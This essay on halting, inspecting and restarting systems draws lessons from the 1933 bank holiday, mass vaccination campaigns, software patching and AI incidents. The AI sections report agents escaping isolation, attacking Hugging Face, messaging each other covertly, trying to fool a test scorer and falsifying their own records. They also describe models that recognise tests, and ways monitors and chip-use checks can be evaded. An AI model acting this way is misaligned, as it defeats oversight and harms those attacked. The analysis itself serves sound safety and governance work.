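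The inspection itself only kept many of the weakest banks shut and roughly ranked the others. So much money came back within days because of the announcement, which was backed by the promise of unlimited currency. The inspection can't explain the return, since nobody outside the government knew what the examiners had found. For banks, the announcement also improved their actual condition, because a bank that would have failed if its depositors left could survive when they stayed.

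Public trust doesn't make a flawed AI model or an aircraft with a cracked pylon any safer. If a government returned either to service as quickly as the US reopened its banks in 1933, it would restore confidence without reducing the danger. Mistakes were tolerable in 1933 because the RFC could put new capital into a bank that should not have reopened, but a government has no such remedy for an unsafe aircraft or model.

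### Closing banks that nobody visits

In 1933 the government could stop withdrawals by keeping the banks' doors shut. In a modern run, depositors mostly send their money to another bank electronically. The law professor Hilary Allen, in *Digital Bank Holidays* (2024), considers how the United States could stop these transfers if everything else had failed.

The quickest way is for the Federal Reserve to disable all the *master accounts* that banks hold there and use to settle payments with each other. Transfers from one bank to another would then stop, but customers could still withdraw cash and perhaps pay people who used the same bank.

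But many payments can't wait. In 1933 the main difficulty for most people was cashing their pay cheques. Shops gave customers more credit, and railway companies promised not to leave travellers stranded. Allen isn't sure that a modern economy could cope this way. When Cyprus and Greece closed their banks during the eurozone crisis, they left the cash machines on, with a daily limit, so people could buy necessities. That works less well as people and shops stop using cash.

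Officials could instead let some electronic payments through. They might allow everything below a certain amount, keep card payments running while stopping transfers, exempt payrolls, or require approval for large transfers. Each option has its own problems:

- Banks and The Clearing House, a private company that processes many of their payments, would have to cooperate, and they might lose money by doing so.
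- Banks already limit transfers, but the limits differ widely. One survey found a typical limit of $1,000 per transfer at Bank of America and $25,000 a day at Chase. If officials relied on these limits, some customers could move far more than others.
- The more detailed the rules, the more ways people will find round them.
- If a cyberattack started the run, the software that is supposed to tell permitted payments from forbidden ones may not work. For this reason Allen wants businesses to keep accepting cash.

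Allen's shorter article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Digital Bank Holidays*, argues that officials should target wire transfers, which people use for very large sums. American banks don't let customers move a million dollars through instant payment apps, and wires take time to process, so officials have some time to act even in a fast run.

The greatest danger is that people see the closure coming. If depositors hear that they may soon lose access to their money, they have a good reason to withdraw it today, as they did after Michigan's closure. This is the same magnet effect that stock-market circuit breakers have. Closing only the bank in trouble may also prompt withdrawals from other banks. When customers ran on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, closing that bank alone might have stopped the run, but Allen thinks it would more likely have frightened the customers of similar banks. Officials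 will therefore probably have to close all the banks at once, and quickly.

Quick action requires preparation, some of which has to be public. The Federal Reserve's rules let it terminate a master account by giving notice but don't explicitly cover temporary suspension, and Allen doubts that the Federal Reserve would act without clear authority. She wants Congress to grant that authority by law in advance, perhaps requiring the consent of two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and of the Treasury secretary. A law passed years earlier shouldn't start a run by itself, but a leak that officials plan to use it the next day probably would.

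### A procedure for other systems

Officials in 1933 started with a list of every unit and who supervised it, which many systems lack. Without this list, inspectors spend the first days of a halt finding out what they have to inspect. A useful entry gives the unit's owner, its location, the date and result of its last inspection, and the essential services that depend on it.

Inspectors then use these records to sort the units into classes, each of which must pass a different test. Suppose a country with 100 inspectors, each working eight hours a day, has halted 2,000 units. Sorting takes half an hour per unit, or 1,000 hours in all.

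| Class | Test before restart | Units | Hours per unit | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | A good recent record and a short check | 1,200 | 4 | 4,800 |
| Doubtful | A full examination | 600 | 40 | 24,000 |
| Unsafe | None yet; inspectors only make sure it stays off | 200 | 8 | 1,600 |

The length of the inspection in days is

*N* × *h* / (*m* × *w*)

where *N* is the number of units, *h* the average hours per unit, *m* the number of inspectors and *w* the hours each works in a day. Here the total is 31,400 hours, so *h* is 15.7 and the inspection takes just over 39 days. If the inspectors begin with the sound class, 60% of the units can restart after a little more than a week. A full examination of every unit would take 100 days. To finish the sorted inspection within two weeks, the country would need 281 inspectors.

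The time depends mostly on how many units the inspectors call doubtful. If they move 200 units from the sound class to the doubtful one, they add 7,200 hours of work, or nine days. Pressure to reopen will tempt them to class doubtful units as sound, so they should set the criteria for each class before they see how long the queue is. They should also plan for rest. Moley blamed the strain of that March for the decline of Woodin, who was already ill and died the following year.

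A unit that passes gets a licence, which names the person who approved it and the evidence they used. The licence can restrict what the unit does, as with the banks that paid out only new deposits. The inspectors should be able to withdraw a licence, since some banks that reopened in March 1933 closed again within weeks.

Short checks miss some faults. Suppose that 5% of the units in the sound class, or 60, have a serious fault and that the four-hour check finds half of them. The other 30 faulty units would then restart with a licence. To test for this, the inspectors can choose 100 of the units that passed the short check at random and examine them fully before any of the class restarts. This takes five days. With 30 faulty units remaining, the sample would include at least one of them more than nine times in ten. But if the sample is clean, the inspectors can be only about 95% sure that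 fewer than 3% of the licensed units are faulty, so 30 or so faulty units could still remain.

Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a faulty unit can do. A government can manage thirty weak banks if it can lend to them. If a single faulty unit could cause a disaster, the inspectors would have to fully examine every unit in the sound class, which would take 60 days instead of six.

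## Inspecting AI systems during a halt

In 1933 bank examiners mainly had to establish whether each bank was solvent. Inspectors of halted AI systems need to find out whether the systems are really off, what they did before they stopped, and whether they are safe to restart. Nobody can test a model without running it, so an order that stops every copy also stops the tests that could end the halt. The order therefore has to name isolated computers on which testing may continue.

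| Question | What a halt makes easier | What a halt makes impossible | What to save before shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the systems off? | Noticing a computer that is still working | Measuring normal use for comparison | Chip serial numbers, recent power and network readings |
| What happened? | Copying records that no longer change | Watching the agents at work | Logs, weights, the contents of each machine's memory |
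| Is the model safe to run? | Finding chips and staff for large tests | Seeing how the model behaves with real users | The exact weights, with the model's instructions, tools and safeguards |

Engineers should disconnect a suspect machine from the network, copy its working memory and only then switch it off. Working memory is lost when the power goes off, and it may hold the only record of what an agent did in its last minutes. The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve operating records could include such copies.

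### Checking that the systems are off

Inspectors need a register that gives each chip's serial number, owner and location. They visit the sites, count a sample of the chips and compare the result with the register. If chips are missing, somebody may be running them elsewhere.

Power meters help inspectors detect secret use of the chips at a site. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre normally uses 100 megawatts, give or take 5. Secretly running 1,000 chips there would add about 1.4 megawatts, which nobody would notice. During a halt, the site might need a steady 10 megawatts for cooling and idle machines, so an extra 1.4 would be obvious. Inspectors would probably still miss 16 chips, which use only about 0.02 megawatts. If the building also runs an exempt hospital system, its power use varies throughout the day, and much more secret computing would go unnoticed. Officials should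 therefore put exempt work on racks with their own meters.

Large transfers are easy to detect from network readings. Copying two terabytes of weights over a line that carries one gigabit per second, for example, takes almost four and a half hours. A chatbot's reply is harder to detect because it is only a few thousand bytes and could pass for maintenance traffic.

### Monitored sites across borders

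MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would extend such checks to every country that joined. Members would have to move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips from 2022) into registered sites that an international body monitors. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and require supervision of those between 10^22 and 10^24.

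An H100 chip can do at most about 10^15 calculations a second. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the banned amount of computation, so inspectors can mostly leave smaller groups alone. But those 16 chips would pass the lower limit in 18 days, and an owner might secretly link several small groups.

Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory, visit the registered sites and demand entry to places where they suspected hidden chips. Governments would also use their own satellites and spies. The treaty would ban some research too, because better methods can reduce the number of chips that a dangerous model needs. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers to detect banned research. This is probably the weakest part of the scheme, since a new training method can be written down in a notebook and easily hidden.

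| Task | What exists in 2026 | What somebody would have to build first |
|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Sales records, and satellite images of large sites | An international register that includes chips already sold |
| Concentrate them | Data centres that already hold large numbers | Space for the rest, and a legal duty to move them |
| Check their use | Power meters, cameras, seals and site visits | An inspectorate with a right of entry, and trusted equipment that tells training from inference |
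| Oversee research | Company records and some legal protection for whistleblowers | A definition of forbidden research, and inspectors who can recognise it |

The treaty leaves existing models in use, so its inspectors would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work without learning a company's secrets. In a whole-system halt, inspectors would mostly need to check that the chips were idle, which is much easier. But a government that ordered a halt next month would have only the means of inspection that exist now, and no right to enter a data centre abroad.

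### The Hugging Face reviews

The reviews that followed the attack on Hugging Face are the best available example of an inspection of what AI agents did, although no authority ordered a halt. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike to check what the models had done inside the networks, and with METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026).

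*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the assessment of behaviour. OpenAI first gave the three reviewers two days on its premises and about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. It later invited the reviewers back twice, for six days in all, and gave them a much broader set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and had spoken to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

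The reviewers concluded that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of these had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be seeking information about the test's automatic scorer so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of its own record, though the reviewers found only small trials of this technique.

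Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that this analysis was 91 pages long and OpenAI's own report was 37. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their task did not include checking its claims.

### What the reviewers could not check

They could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain the model, and the weights still exist. But while the weights stay encrypted, nobody can test what the agents would have done in other circumstances.

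The reviewers also couldn't rule out that agents had altered the evidence. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't copy the agents' messages until 20 July. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the system that stored the messages. Wijk and colleagues think tampering was unlikely, because they saw only failed attempts and the agents had little reason to delete messages. A copy made on 13 July would at least have removed any doubt about tampering during the following week.

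OpenAI had also agreed a narrow scope with them. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, whether OpenAI's planned repairs would help or whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. California has since raised this last question in court. It sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

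The amount of material is a more general difficulty. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of *tokens*, the words and word fragments that models read and write. If they averaged five million, one person reading full-time at 20,000 tokens an hour would need about 160 years to read them all. The reviewers instead had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the transcripts, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. One reviewer, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' analysis was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind the other 5% of the agents in the incident, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had misled them.

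A strict whole-system halt would have switched off GPT-5.6 Sol and made this review impossible in the time available. Inspectors need an exemption for the AI they use, preferably a model from a developer they are not investigating.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. In return, the reviewers could state whether it had removed anything important, and they say it had not, except where the report notes it. They took no payment apart from the credits. They admit that, while negotiating the text, they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers in, a worry that inspectors with a legal right of entry wouldn't have.

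METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It would include finding the causes in training and checking whether the planned remedies would work. An order that expires after 14 days would often need renewing before investigators had an answer.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

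The attack also prompted Anthropic to search the transcripts of its past hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day, after finding signs that a model might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three break-ins at real organisations, and on 27 July it notified them. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

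Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, a rate of one per 47,002 runs. Six runs were affected, four of which attacked the same organisation, so the rate of affected runs was one in 23,501.

The search was quick but incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found some it had overlooked, including evidence of a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This turned up no further case as serious. Four incidents in 481 million is about one in 120 million, a rate about 2,500 times lower than the first search suggested. But the wider search included many runs in which a break-in was never likely, so the lower rate doesn't show that the models are that much safer. Neither rate shows how often a model attacks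 a real company when it has both a hacking task and an open internet connection, which is what an inspector would most like to know.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It said a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the connection open, and the models, which had been told they were offline, had mostly taken the real systems for part of a simulation. Researchers later restarted Mythos 5 from points in its own transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly affected what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model was reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic could not have learned this from the logs alone, so investigators need to be able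 to run a model in isolation even when they only want to explain something it has already done.

### Testing whether a model is safe to run

A halt frees a lot of computers, so testers could run thousands of agents together, as in the Hugging Face incident, without competing with customers for chips. If training has stopped too, the developer won't replace the model halfway through the tests.

The tests are a hazard, since the break-ins at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's four victims all began during tests. Before starting, inspectors should themselves try every route from the test computers to the internet, because Anthropic and its partner each failed to notice the open connection for months.

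Passing even a long series of tests doesn't prove that a model is safe, because the model may recognise a test and behave differently. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often tell tests from real use. In 2026, Anthropic found that two of its newer models took harmful actions in a simulated test only after stating that it was simulated.

Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 real tasks. If it behaved the same way in tests, it would pass all of 3,000 tests only about 5% of the time, so a clean result would be reassuring. But suppose it recognises 90% of tests and never fails those. Its failure rate in tests falls to one in 10,000, and it passes all 3,000 about 74% of the time. Adding more tests of the same kind would help much less than adding a few that the model can't distinguish from real work.

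Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's imitation of the incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and its successors, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, did so about 30% of the time. The successors might have been more careful if they had thought the targets were real, or they might just have been making excuses, as Mythos 5 apparently did. Anthropic is unsure how concerning their 30% rate is.

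Testers also have to think of the right situation to test. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of behaviour this serious, partly because the company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said in the same piece that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to many agents.

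Inspectors can check the safeguards separately from the model. When Anthropic replayed its incidents to its monitoring systems, the new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the reasoning led it to treat the events as unreal. A developer that wants to restart a model will therefore need a safety case, a written argument that includes more than test scores.

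### Evaluators inside the companies

Inspectors who already know a developer's systems could start much sooner than newcomers. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic first named Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic would pay for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a developer should do this job.

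METR is a stronger choice of inspector. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical part of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

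OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organisations and a different task for each:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce is reviewing the quality of the company's own alignment tests.
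- Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

These are useful tasks, but the access is narrower than Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can hold substantive conversations only with approved employees unless it involves OpenAI first, and that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The engagements are also short. Apollo's involves six people and lasts four months, and Transluce's lasts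 six weeks.

By early December, Anthropic had largely kept its promise with one evaluator, and OpenAI had begun a weaker version. The public can see less than the evaluators can. On 5 November, METR published a separate study, which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote at the time that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the missing details could have helped others go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post).

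METR also has an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four break-ins, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* makes clear that the November study didn't cover the break-ins, and no results from the investigation are known to have appeared by early December. If officials ordered a halt, METR's team at Anthropic could probably start copying records the same day. At OpenAI, the assessors would first have to negotiate access to anything outside their four tasks.

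## Mass inoculation: protecting every unit in a short time

When an inspection finds the same weakness in every unit, there are no sound units to release first, and all of them need protection. Boston tried to protect its residents in the eighteenth century, when smallpox threatened nearly everyone who had not already had it.

### Boston's general inoculations

To inoculate someone, a doctor put matter from a smallpox sore into a small cut in the skin. The illness was usually mild and left the patient immune, but it was infectious, so Washington isolated his inoculated soldiers. *On Infection from Inoculated Small Pox*, a letter to a medical journal in 1811, describes an inoculated child whose parents kept a shop in a small court. Seventeen people caught smallpox from the child, and eight of them died.

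Inoculating a few families at a time could therefore do more harm than good. A town that did so for a year would have infectious patients all year, surrounded by people who weren't yet immune. If everyone were inoculated within a few weeks, hardly anyone would be left to infect.

The Boston physician William Douglass made a similar complaint during the epidemic of 1721. *On the Contagion of Inoculated Small-Pox* recounts that he blamed inoculation for the disease spreading so fast, since an outbreak nineteen years earlier had spread gradually over ten to twelve months and killed fewer than 400 people. His comparison is weak evidence, because doctors inoculated fewer than 300 people in 1721, while nearly 6,000 caught smallpox naturally. The epidemic would probably have spread quickly without inoculation.

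In 1764 Boston treated nearly everyone in one short period. Officials first tried to isolate the sick. Paul Revere's family had to stay at home after one of his children caught smallpox, according to the National Park Service. When isolation failed, the townspeople voted to allow inoculation, which ran from 13 March to 20 April. The Overseers of the Poor cared for 1,025 poor residents who were inoculated, which the town had never done in an earlier epidemic (US Deadly Events' *1763, Dec-July 1764 — Smallpox Epidemic, Boston (170) & Cambridge (6), MA colony*). This was prudent because poor people left out would have been surrounded by infectious neighbours.

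Of the 4,977 people inoculated, 46 (0.9%) died. Of the 699 who caught smallpox naturally, 124 (17.7%) died, a rate 19 times as high. The table compares these figures with those from the earlier epidemics. The 1752 figures come from US Deadly Events' *1752 — Early in year through at least Summer, Small-Pox Epidemic, Boston, MA*.

| Epidemic | Inoculated, as a share of all cases | Deaths after inoculation | Deaths after natural infection | Deaths, all cases |
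|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1721 | About 5% | 2% | 14% | About 14% |
| 1752 | 28% | 1.5% | 9.1% | 7% |
| 1764 | 88% | 0.9% | 17.7% | 3% |

The two groups in 1764 are not strictly comparable. People chose inoculation while they were healthy, and doctors could turn away the frail. Some mild natural cases may have gone unrecorded, which would make natural smallpox look deadlier than it was. Anyone who caught the disease from an inoculated neighbour counted as a natural case, so inoculation may have caused some of the 124 deaths. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain a nineteenfold gap. In the 1720s natural smallpox had killed at about eight times the rate of inoculation in Boston and seven times in England, although the doctors used different methods (James Lind Library's *Zabdiel Boylston's evaluation of inoculation against smallpox*).

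A Bostonian also had to consider the chance of escaping smallpox. At the 1764 death rates, inoculation was the safer choice only if the chance of catching the disease was above about 5% (0.9% divided by 17.7%). Inoculation would have been a needless risk in a year without smallpox, but during an epidemic the chance of catching the disease was far higher than 5%. In 1752, at least nine in ten people who stayed in Boston without immunity or inoculation fell ill.

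### New York in 1947

The smallpox vaccine contains a related, much milder virus, so New York could vaccinate its residents in any order.

In March 1947 Eugene Le Bar, who had travelled from Mexico by bus, died in a New York hospital. Doctors discovered only after his death that he had smallpox. More cases appeared, and on 4 April the health commissioner, Israel Weinstein, urged everyone who had not been vaccinated since childhood to get another dose. More than 600,000 people did so in the first week, according to City & State New York (2021). Demand rose after a second death on 13 April made the front page, and by 16 April the city had run short of vaccine. A delivery of a million doses soon relieved the shortage.

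The usual figure for the whole campaign is 6.35 million people vaccinated in a month, or 81% of the city's 7.8 million residents. The vaccine supply makes this hard to believe. According to Rockefeller University's *The Last Mass Vaccine Campaign in New York City*, the city started with about half a million doses, vaccine makers promised around two million and the military provided some 800,000, roughly three million in total. The makers may have sent more later. *Millions Vaccinated* (Chronicle (Levin), 1947) reported a state official's estimate at the time that 4.5 million people had received the vaccine in three weeks. City Limits notes that estimates vary widely and gives "at least 2.5 million", which would still be about 90,000 people a day for four weeks.

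Twelve people in the city caught smallpox, and two of them died. It isn't clear that mass vaccination ended the outbreak, because health workers had isolated or vaccinated all of Le Bar's known contacts by 15 April, before the busiest days of the wider campaign. The last few million vaccinations may have protected New Yorkers mainly against cases contact tracing had missed. The vaccinations seem to have done little harm. Researchers who later examined the city's death records found no rise in deaths from heart disease, though they couldn't have detected a very small one.

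### Live virus in the polio vaccine

On 12 April 1955 scientists announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked, and the US government licensed it the same day. Manufacturers made it by killing poliovirus with formaldehyde. In the main part of the vaccine trial, 57 of every 100,000 children given a dummy injection developed paralytic polio that season, compared with 16 of every 100,000 given the vaccine.

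Within two weeks, doctors were reporting paralysis in newly vaccinated children. Most had received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California, which withdrew it on 27 April at the government's request. On 7 May Surgeon General Leonard Scheele suspended the national programme, including vaccine from the other makers, so that government scientists could review each plant and its records. They cleared Parke-Davis first, about a week later, and released other vaccine as it passed review. By the end of May the government had issued stricter rules for production and testing.

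Cutter had released about 120,000 doses from two batches that contained live virus. The vaccine permanently paralysed 51 of the children who received it and killed five. Vaccinated children also passed the virus on to relatives and neighbours, paralysing 113 and killing five. More than two-thirds of the people paralysed had never had the injection. Cutter had accidentally repeated the problem with Boston's piecemeal inoculation, in which inoculated people could infect those who had not been inoculated.

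In the trial, a good vaccine prevented 41 cases of paralysis per 100,000 children in one season, so the 164 victims roughly equalled the cases prevented by vaccinating 400,000 children. By the same estimate, halting vaccination would lead to about 410 more cases of paralysis for every million children who missed their injections before the summer. The real number would have been lower for children who had time for only one of the three injections used in the trial. A halt of a week or two in May therefore did little harm, but one lasting the whole summer would have done a lot. This is a good argument for releasing each maker's vaccine as soon as it passed.

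Better reporting might have prevented the accident. Cutter had found live virus in earlier batches and thrown them away, but the rules did not require it to tell the government. The official safety tests also used small samples. If one dose in 1,000 contains live virus, a test of 100 doses will miss it nine times in ten.

### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a swine influenza that resembled the virus of 1918. Tests suggested it had infected more than 200 others at the base. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so in August Congress made the federal government responsible for claims. Vaccination began on 1 October.

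The government suspended the programme on 16 December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis, usually temporary. By then about 45 million people had received the vaccine. Investigators later estimated that it had caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 450 in all. About 30 vaccinated people with the syndrome died. No swine flu epidemic occurred, and the government eventually paid about $90 million in compensation.

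The programme was a reasonable bet if an epidemic was at all likely, though it looks foolish in hindsight. The influenza pandemic of 1957 killed about 70,000 Americans, or one in 2,400. A similar pandemic would have killed nearly 19,000 of the 45 million, and a vaccine that was 70% effective would have saved about 13,000 of them. The vaccine caused 30 deaths, so the programme could be expected to prevent more deaths than it caused if the probability of such a pandemic was above about one in 400. This calculation leaves out the financial cost and the people who were paralysed but survived.

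By December that probability was much lower than in March, because nobody had found the virus spreading anywhere. The government could restart vaccination if the virus appeared, so it lost little by stopping. Albert Sabin, who had developed a rival polio vaccine, had proposed during the summer that the government store the vaccine and use it only if swine flu returned. Storing it would have avoided the injuries but risked starting vaccination too late. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the next health secretary, criticised officials for not deciding separately whether to make the vaccine and whether to use it.

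The trials before October included only several thousand people, too few to find the problem. Researchers must vaccinate about 300,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one person in 100,000. But officials could have vaccinated a million people first and waited six weeks. They would have expected one or two cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome by chance and about ten more from the vaccine, enough to notice.

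| Remedy | Harm to those treated | Danger at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation, Boston, 1764 | One death per 108 people | Smallpox throughout the town |
| Contaminated Cutter vaccine, 1955 | One permanent paralysis per 2,350 doses | Polio every summer |
| Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | About one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome per 100,000 people | One outbreak at an army base |

Bostonians accepted a remedy about a thousand times as risky as the one that Americans abandoned in 1976, and both were right.

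### Why a patch endangers the unpatched

Software makers protect computers by publishing *patches*, small changes that repair a flaw. A patch "only protects you once you've installed it", the computer scientist Craig Costello told Information Age in *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*. As with Boston's inoculations, treating some units puts the others in more danger, because anyone can compare the old program with the new one and see what changed. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* describes a system that Google reported in November 2026. It compared versions of popular website software, worked out what each patch had repaired, wrote an attack and used it on sites that hadn't yet updated, without a person approving each step.

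Suppose a million machines need a patch, and each day a tenth of those still unpatched install it. If attackers need two weeks to develop an attack, about 229,000 machines will still be vulnerable when it arrives. If they need only one day, 900,000 will be, and tripling the patching rate to 30% a day would only reduce that to 700,000.

Keeping the flaw secret isn't a safe alternative, since other people may find it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the team behind OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote logins, has several times seen an AI tool find a flaw and another researcher then find it independently. The team has decided to publish repairs more often instead of saving them up.

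Companies receive too many patches to test and install them all quickly. Microsoft repaired nearly 1,100 flaws in its November 2026 release alone, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. But companies don't need to treat every patch as urgent. Of roughly 95,000 software flaws catalogued in 2026, only about 200 had appeared by mid-November on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use. When the government added an OpenSSH flaw to that list in November, federal agencies had three days to repair it. The list is a sensible place to start, though it includes a flaw only after someone has used it in an attack.

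### Disconnecting, rebuilding and reconnecting

If attackers are already inside the machines, installing a patch is not enough. It closes the hole but doesn't remove the intruder.

In January 2024 Ivanti disclosed two flaws in its Connect Secure devices, which let staff log in to their employer's network from outside. Together, the flaws let an attacker take control of a device without a password. Ivanti had no patch ready. By the middle of the month, researchers had found more than 1,700 compromised devices worldwide. On 19 January the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to apply a temporary workaround, but attackers found ways round it.

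On 31 January CISA gave the agencies about 48 hours to disconnect every affected device. An agency could reconnect a device only after completing these steps:

1. Save its settings, then reset it to its factory state.
2. Rebuild it with a patched version of the software and restore the settings.
3. Cancel and replace every certificate, key and password that the device had held or exposed.

Agencies also had to search for intruders in any systems that had been connected to the device, and assume that attackers had stolen the accounts linked to it. They had to reset the passwords of those accounts twice by 1 March.

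This was a whole-system halt on a small scale. CISA had a defined list of agencies, legal authority over them, a deadline and a written restart condition. Agencies that had another way for staff to log in could keep working. Many vulnerable devices outside these agencies stayed connected because the order did not cover private companies or state governments, which CISA could only advise.

The restart condition may also have been too weak. At the end of February CISA warned that Ivanti's own checking tool had failed to detect some break-ins. CISA had also shown in its laboratory that an attacker might keep control of a device even after a factory reset. Ivanti replied that it knew of no such case among customers who had followed its instructions. CISA had to take two of its own systems offline after attackers got in through Ivanti products.

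### A faulty update

A remedy sent quickly to every machine can break them all just as quickly if it is faulty. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a small file to help its software recognise new attacks. The software was built to handle 20 inputs, but the file made it look for a twenty-first. Because the software ran in the most privileged part of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

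CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Many of the computers crashed each time they started, so they couldn't download a repair, and technicians had to delete the file by hand on each one. It took ten days to get about 99% of them running again.

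CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of its main program, but it sent files like this one to everyone at once because they were meant to stop new attacks. It has since begun to release them in stages. If it had sent the faulty file to 1% of the computers first and waited an hour, only about 85,000 would have crashed.

Waiting an hour adds little risk with most dangers. Infections that double every day grow by 3% in an hour, but those that double every two hours grow by 41%, so a ten-minute wait makes more sense for them. Unlike Guillain-Barré syndrome, a crash is visible within minutes, so even a very short first stage would have revealed this fault. It wouldn't reveal one that appears only weeks later or under unusual conditions.

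### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic began trying to repair the world's most important software before hackers had AI as capable as its own. Its unreleased model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave the model, along with up to $100 million in credits, to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software.

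In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It also admitted that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later, it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards it evidently considered sufficient, so defenders had a head start of about two months.

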